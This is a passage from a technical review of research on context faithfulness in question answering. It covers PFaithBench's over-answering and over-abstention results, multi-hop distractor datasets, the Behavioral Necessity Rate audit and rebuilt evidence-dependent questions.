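One single-hop question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient context is a paragraph on private schooling that mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient version is identical except that it leaves out "in Massachusetts in 1852". Both versions list four court cases, including one from 1925. A model's two responses could count in several ways:

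| With the evidence | Without the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "1852" | "I don't know" | Credit on the strict score |
| "1852" | "1852" | Over-answering and leakage |
| "1852" | "1925" | Over-answering without leakage |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know" | Over-abstention |
| "1925" | "I don't know" | No over-answering or over-abstention, but no strict credit |

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, counting the 12 Qwen models twice because each can answer with or without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer). They report that 35 of the 39 over-answered much more than they over-abstained, though their averages show this for only 34. They suggest that training methods that reward correct answers and treat abstentions like wrong answers may encourage models to guess.

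Thinking often increased over-answering. On multi-hop questions, it raised Qwen3.6-27B's rate from 41.3% to 79.1% but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 47.0% to 32.2%.

Averaged over each model family and all four sets, only 15–41% of the over-answers matched the reference answer. These figures understate how often models answered from memory, because the reference answers for the false ConFiQA passages are also false. In one example, the passage gives the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan. Llama-3.3-70B answered "Catalan" when it had this sentence and "Spanish" when it didn't, reasoning from her birthplace, Havana. Zhang and colleagues describe this as leakage from memory, but their formula doesn't count it, because "Spanish" doesn't match the reference.

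### The gap between single-hop and multi-hop questions

Models did worse on the multi-hop set, with 37 of the 39 over-answering more often there than on the single-hop set. These are the percentages for three of them:

| Model | Over-answering, single-hop | Over-answering, multi-hop | Strict score, single-hop | Strict score, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.0 | 38.8 | 75.3 | 49.6 |
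| Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking | 54.5 | 79.1 | 44.1 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.7 | 37.2 | 64.7 | 49.3 |

Part of the 26-point gap between Gemma-4-31B's single-hop and multi-hop strict scores comes from weaker answers when the evidence is present. With sufficient contexts, the model answered 94.1% of the single-hop questions correctly and 84.5% of the multi-hop ones. Its single-hop strict score equals the product of that 94.1% and the 80.1% of insufficient contexts on which it abstained. Replacing 94.1% with 84.5% lowers the product to about 68%. By this estimate, weaker answers account for about 8 of the 26 points, and more frequent over-answering accounts for the other 18.

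The over-answering figures are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues made the two sets of insufficient contexts differently. For SQuAD, a language model rewrote each paragraph, removing or replacing sentences that mentioned the answer. Two postgraduate students then checked the results and rejected 238 of the 1,000. For the multi-hop set, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen supporting passage with an irrelevant one and kept all 1,000 questions.

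The paper's appendix is unclear about whether anyone checked the multi-hop contexts. It states that people verified all evaluation samples, but it describes checking only the SQuAD and ConFiQA rewrites. If people did check the multi-hop set, they rejected nothing, which would be surprising given what earlier studies found about HotpotQA.

Min and colleagues count 34% of bridge questions as needing only one paragraph, whatever the distractors are. A random replacement would leave that paragraph in place about half the time, so roughly 17% of HotpotQA's bridge questions could still have sufficient evidence. A model that answered them would be faithful, but PFaithBench would score each answer as over-answering. The share for the whole multi-hop set could be quite different, because the set also includes comparison questions and questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

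A training experiment in the same paper suggests that the multi-hop questions are much easier to answer without the missing passage than the single-hop ones. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only on answerable questions, it answered almost every question in both sets, even when the context was insufficient. It was right on 52.8% of the multi-hop questions and 12.7% of the single-hop ones. Memory may explain part of this difference, since SQuAD often asks about minor details. Lucky guesses on comparison questions, shortcuts and evidence left in the context could explain the rest.

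Six of the models also appear in *FaithEval*, where GPT-4o removed the evidence from HotpotQA and SQuAD contexts in the same way. Two of the six are small Phi models, whose FaithEval scores depend heavily on whether they used the exact word "unknown". The table compares how often the other four abstained, in percent:

| Model | FaithEval, SQuAD | FaithEval, HotpotQA | PFaithBench, single-hop | PFaithBench, multi-hop |
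|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61.2 | 62.8 | 79.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 44.8 | 54.6 | 43.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67.6 | 62.8 | 69.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.4 | 58.8 | 57.5 | 29.1 |

For these four models, the multi-hop penalty is at most about 8 points in FaithEval and between 11 and 28 points in PFaithBench. The prompts differ, and PFaithBench also includes 2WikiMultiHopQA, but much of the difference probably comes from how each benchmark removes the evidence. FaithEval's rewriting removes the evidence for the answer itself. When PFaithBench replaces the passage for the first step of a chain, the answer often remains in the text, and a model has to notice that nothing connects that answer to the question.

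Being faithful on multi-hop questions includes noticing a missing link, as in the earlier bonobo example, and a single-hop test can't measure that. PFaithBench's gap therefore probably includes both unfaithful answers that skip a missing link and faithful answers that the benchmark wrongly counts as unfaithful. To estimate how many there are of each, people would need to judge which of the 1,000 multi-hop contexts still support the answer.

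### Training models to abstain

Training a model on examples of abstention doesn't always teach it when to abstain. Joren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where their rater had judged the context insufficient. After training, the model abstained on 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. If the rater mislabelled many MuSiQue contexts, some of the 400 examples would have taught the model to abstain when the context contained the evidence.

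Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on a reward for each response. When the context was insufficient, the model earned 1 point for abstaining and lost 1 for answering. When the context was sufficient, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for abstaining.

They wanted to know whether a model trained this way would learn to judge the evidence or just to recognize the kind of question. In one version of the training, all the answerable questions were multi-hop and all the unanswerable ones were single-hop. Another version reversed this. In a third, both kinds of question appeared with both kinds of context. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

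| Training | Over-answering, multi-hop | Over-abstention, multi-hop | Over-answering, single-hop | Over-abstention, single-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Multi-hop answerable, single-hop unanswerable | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Single-hop answerable, multi-hop unanswerable | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Paired contexts | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

With mismatched training, the model mostly learned to answer one kind of question and abstain on the other. When all the unanswerable training questions were multi-hop, it abstained on 95.6% of multi-hop questions even when given the evidence. It behaved much the same on ConFiQA's true passages as on SQuAD's, over-answering 83.2% of the time after this training and 5.9% after the reverse. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-4B.

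If a benchmark takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different datasets, a model could score well by recognizing which dataset a question came from. High scores on such a benchmark aren't good evidence that a model can tell whether a passage supports an answer.

Paired training largely removed the problem. It also raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict score from 39.5 to 75.3 on single-hop questions and from 30.0 to 61.0 on multi-hop ones. However, the researchers made the training contexts the same way as the test contexts and didn't check them by hand. In the multi-hop set, every insufficient context has an irrelevant passage in place of a supporting one. A model could therefore learn to abstain when a passage doesn't belong, without checking whether the others support an answer.

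## Checking that each document in a chain is needed, from 2024

Zhang and colleagues removed a supporting passage to test whether a model would abstain. Removing a passage can also show whether a question requires it. If models still answer correctly without the passage, their correct answers with it are weak evidence that they used it. Researchers first tried to prevent this by adding false evidence to mislead models that take shortcuts, and later began to measure how often models need each document.

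### False chains that look right

The fake paragraphs that Jiang and Bansal added to HotpotQA in 2019 no longer mislead language models. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested three open models on 2,000 of those altered questions, and none scored lower than on the originals. They then wrote more convincing evidence, in four steps:

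1. They took HotpotQA questions that earlier researchers had split into two parts. One asks how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games.
2. A program changed one detail of the question, in this case "home" to "playoff".
3. GPT-4 wrote two paragraphs that answer the changed question. In one, the team plays its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena. In the other, that arena holds 4,500 spectators.
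4. The new paragraphs replaced two ordinary distractors, so the context still had ten paragraphs.

A model that overlooks the word "home" can follow this false chain to "4,500". GPT-3.5's F1 fell from 77.2 to 52.7 on the altered questions. GPT-4's fell less, from 87.1 to 79.9 with one false chain and from 91.1 to 77.0 with two. For three of the four language models tested both ways, paragraphs that formed a chain lowered scores more than unconnected ones.

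Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the false chains don't affect people, but their evidence is weak. Five participants read only the relevant sentences for 49 questions and averaged 70.6%. Nobody answered the same questions without the false sentences, so it is unclear how much those sentences lowered the score.

Two later datasets use the same idea. FalseCoTQA, which Serbanescu, Alavi and colleagues released in 2025, adds false chains grounded in factual knowledge, according to Tao and colleagues. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, combined false chains with invented facts. They had a language model replace the answer to every step of a MuSiQue question with something invented, then rewrite the gold passages to match. They also added one false chain per step, each leaving the true chain at a different point. These are exact-match scores:

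| Context | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold passages | 59.1 | 35.0 |
| Gold passages with invented answers | 50.9 | 24.8 |
| Invented answers and false chains | 47.7 | 19.3 |
| No passages | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The zeros show that models can't recall the final answers, but a model could still find the answer in the last passage and ignore the rest.

Scores also fell as the chains grew longer. GPT-4o's F1 was 52.8 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step ones and 36.5 on four-step ones. But four-step questions also came with four false chains, compared with two for two-step questions, so the extra steps may not explain the whole decline.

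### Why a lower score is not enough

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 two-step questions correctly, 40 by using both documents and 40 by a shortcut. False chains then reduce its score to 60. With that same score, the share of remaining correct answers that used both documents could be two thirds, if all 20 lost answers came from shortcuts, or one third, if all 20 came from using both documents.

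Removing a document gives more direct evidence of whether it is needed. Bhuiya and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B on questions from the DiRe probe without the paragraph that links the question to the answer. The model still had an F1 of 44.2, compared with 68.7 on the original questions.

In September 2026, Tao and colleagues turned this kind of removal into a standard measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR). They start with the questions that a model answers correctly with the full context. For each one, they remove one piece of required evidence, ask the question again, restore the evidence and repeat with the next piece. If question $i$ has $n_i$ pieces of evidence and the answer fails for $f_i$ of the removals, then

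$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{f_i}{n_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions answered correctly at the start. Here are three questions with invented results:

| Question | Pieces of evidence | Removals that make the answer fail | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which city was the author of *Frankenstein* born? | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What was the former name of the animal that the Congo reserve protects? | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
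| What currency is used where Billy Giles died? | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The model learned "London" in training, so removing either passage doesn't change its answer. It finds "pygmy chimpanzee" by picking the only animal in the text, so it needs the passage about the bonobo but not the one about the reserve. It needs all three passages for the last question. The BNR averages the share of passages needed for each question, which gives (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or 50%. Pooling the seven removals would give 4/7, or 57%, because the longest chain would count for more.

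An answer could also fail because deleting any text disturbs the model, or because the model's answers vary between runs. To control for this, Tao and colleagues deleted unrelated text of similar length. On MuSiQue, 97–98% of correct answers stayed correct after this deletion, compared with 73–76% when a gold paragraph was missing. Two or three points of a BNR may therefore be unrelated to the evidence.

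### The audit of existing datasets

Tao and colleagues ran the test on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They used 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other datasets. The table gives averages for the three models, in percent. The first three columns of figures are accuracy:

| Dataset | Full context | Unrelated text removed | One piece of evidence removed | BNR |
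|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| Plausible Distractors | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

The 2019 shortcuts alone cannot explain rates as low as those on the three standard datasets. Those shortcuts skip the first document but still depend on the one that contains the answer. A model that always used them would have a BNR of 50% on two-step questions and about 41% on this mix of MuSiQue questions. HotpotQA's 16.6% means that at least two thirds of the correct answers stayed correct even when the evidence containing the answer was missing.

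Memory and lucky guesses on comparison questions are two likely reasons. Some of the evidence may also have remained, and a model is being faithful if it gives an answer that the remaining text supports. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers deleted only the marked sentences from one article and left the rest of the paragraph. On MuSiQue they deleted the whole paragraph, which may partly explain the higher BNR there.

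The prompt probably lowered the rates too, because it told models to give only the answer and did not offer the option to abstain. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports near-zero accuracy on MuSiQue without documents, but most of the models it tested responded "Unanswerable". A model may respond this way even if it remembers the answer, so the result doesn't rule out memory as an explanation for the low BNR.

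Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, ran a similar removal test in which they told models to use only the context. They preferred to remove a gold passage that the model had reported using. GPT-5.2's accuracy on 100 HotpotQA questions fell 21 points, from 69% to 48%, compared with 11.5 points in the audit. The instruction and the choice of passage could each explain part of the difference.

They also found that removing one passage at a time can understate how much a model relies on the text. On 51 HotpotQA questions, removing either of two gold passages lowered Qwen-3 8B's F1 by about 20 points, while removing both lowered it by 49. In 13.7% of cases, the answer survived the removal of either passage alone but failed when both were removed. One such question was about the *Animorphs* book series, which the model could identify from either of two articles. The BNR for that question would be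 0, although the answer came from the text.

### Rebuilding the questions

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that a model would need every step. One of their examples, about a manuscript in a museum, shows the method:

1. They replace the names in the question, the evidence and the answer with invented ones. The question is now about Evan Hale, whose son Liam wrote *Winter Letters*, which is on display at the Harbor Museum.
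2. They split some facts into parts. One sentence lists *Winter Letters* as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another gives the Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7.
3. They add complete competing chains. Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at the West Museum. A model now has to notice whether the writer is the son or the nephew.
4. They insert the new sentences into the original passages. Programs and language models check that the evidence is complete and that no competing chain leads to a second valid answer.

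The researchers did not use the results of the removal test to choose which questions to keep. After they had fixed the dataset, people checked 100 questions and found errors in two.

BNR rose from 27.4% on the original questions to 94.4% on the rebuilt ones. The three models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, compared with 86–89% of the originals. BNR covers only questions that a model gets right, but a change in which questions those were does not seem to explain the increase, because BNR rose by about as much, 67–70 points, on questions that a model answered correctly in both versions.

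About two thirds of the wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a competing chain. These models were given the evidence but followed the wrong relation, so the lower scores mainly reflect errors in reading or reasoning rather than answers from memory.

### Separating memory from cues in the text

To find out which changes mattered, Tao and colleagues added them in stages to 80 of the questions. They first discarded seven questions that were flawed in the original dataset. One asked for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father, and all nine models tested answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is true but not the reference answer.

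The table gives averages for the remaining 73 questions, in percent. The six earlier models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1:

| Version | Accuracy, six earlier models | Accuracy, three recent models | BNR, three recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Rewritten evidence, no competing chains | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| Rewritten evidence and all competing chains | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

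Rewriting the evidence more than doubled the BNR but hardly changed the recent models' accuracy. The new answers are invented names that no model could have memorized, so the models had probably still answered many of the original questions correctly from memory after a removal. But the rewriting also split some facts into parts, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

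Even then, the models answered correctly after 42% of removals. They couldn't have remembered the answers, so they must have taken them from the remaining text, for example by choosing the only museum linked to a manuscript. Competing chains add a second museum in such cases, and with them the models answered correctly after only 9% of removals. By this rough estimate, memory and cues in the text were about equally important on the original questions.

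The competing chains raise BNR partly by giving models a wrong answer to choose. If the sentence about Evan's son is missing, a faithful model abstains. Answering "West Museum" is no more faithful than answering "Harbor Museum", but BNR counts "West Museum" as a failure, just as it counts an abstention. A high BNR therefore shows that the questions need their evidence, but it doesn't show that the model abstains when it should.

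Invented names also remove the knowledge conflict that many tests of faithfulness depend on, because a model has no memory of Evan Hale that could contradict the passage. A model that needs every document about Hale could still answer from memory when a document about a real person contradicts what it remembers. Real users rarely ask about invented people through chains this long, so the scores may not carry over to ordinary searches.

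### Longer documents

Tao and colleagues used the same method with LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents. They wrote 216 questions about invented chains and scattered the evidence through texts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. On the original questions, 16 models scored from 58.3% to 72.2%, a spread of 13.9 points. On the new questions, also multiple-choice, they scored from 35.2% to 94.4%, a spread of 59.2 points.

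Rankings also changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first on the original questions but twelfth on the new ones when models had to write their own answers. Claude Opus 5 led that version with 82.6%.

A wider spread makes it easier to tell models apart, but it doesn't show which ability accounts for the difference. A model has to find scattered sentences, connect them and reject the competing chains, and it can fail at any of these without answering from memory. BNR was 96.5–98.1% for the three models tested, but each figure is based on fewer than 90 questions because the models had answered only 27–41% correctly.

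The researchers also deleted a random fifth of each text. This lowered accuracy by 1.4–2.3 points on the original LongBench v2 questions, compared with 11.4–23.8 points on the new ones. Many of the original questions probably have evidence in several places or can be answered by guessing among the options.

### Looking inside the model

BNR measures only whether an answer changes, not how the model reached it. A model might answer from memory when the context looks complete, but decline to answer when the context has a visible gap. It would then fail after the removal, even though its original answer came from memory.

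Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, looked for the internal components that produce answers in three small models. In one example, the passage places the Space Needle in New York instead of Seattle. They ran the model on this passage and on an unrelated text, then copied the activity of one component from the second run into the first. If the probability of "New York" fell, that component had helped to produce the answer.

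About ten attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, accounted for most of the effect when a model answered from the passage. Answers from memory involved more than 30 heads, few of them in the first group. A similar test could show whether a model took a bridge entity from the passage or from memory. But the researchers identified these heads using one-step questions, and the method requires access to a model's internal activity.

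### The same test on single-hop questions

With one gold passage, BNR is the share of correct answers that are no longer correct when the passage is removed. BNR also depends on the rest of the context. If that includes a full Wikipedia page that repeats the answer, as the page about light bulbs does, even a faithful model could have a BNR near 0.

Tao and colleagues audited only multi-hop datasets. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) came close to a single-hop version of the audit. It measured how often models declined to answer questions from Natural Questions when none of the retrieved documents contained the answer. But it used questions for which the search had failed, and did not compare responses to the same question before and after deleting a document.

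PFaithBench uses the same questions with and without the evidence. Dividing a model's strict score by its accuracy with the evidence gives a minimum BNR, because every question counted in the strict score is one the model answered correctly with the evidence but not without it. For Gemma-4-31B, the minimum is 75.3/94.1, or 80%, on single-hop questions and 49.6/84.5, or 59%, on multi-hop ones. Both figures would be higher if they included questions the model answered correctly with the evidence and wrongly without it.

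The multi-hop minimum is more than three times the 17% that Tao and colleagues found on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two datasets that supplied those questions. Both the models and the instructions differ, since only PFaithBench includes an instruction to abstain when the evidence is missing. BNR values from different prompts are therefore not comparable.

The gap between 80% and 59% is also hard to interpret because the removals for multi-hop questions often leave the answer in the text. A fairer comparison would count only the multi-hop removals that delete the answer, use the same instruction for both kinds of question, and report abstentions separately from wrong answers.
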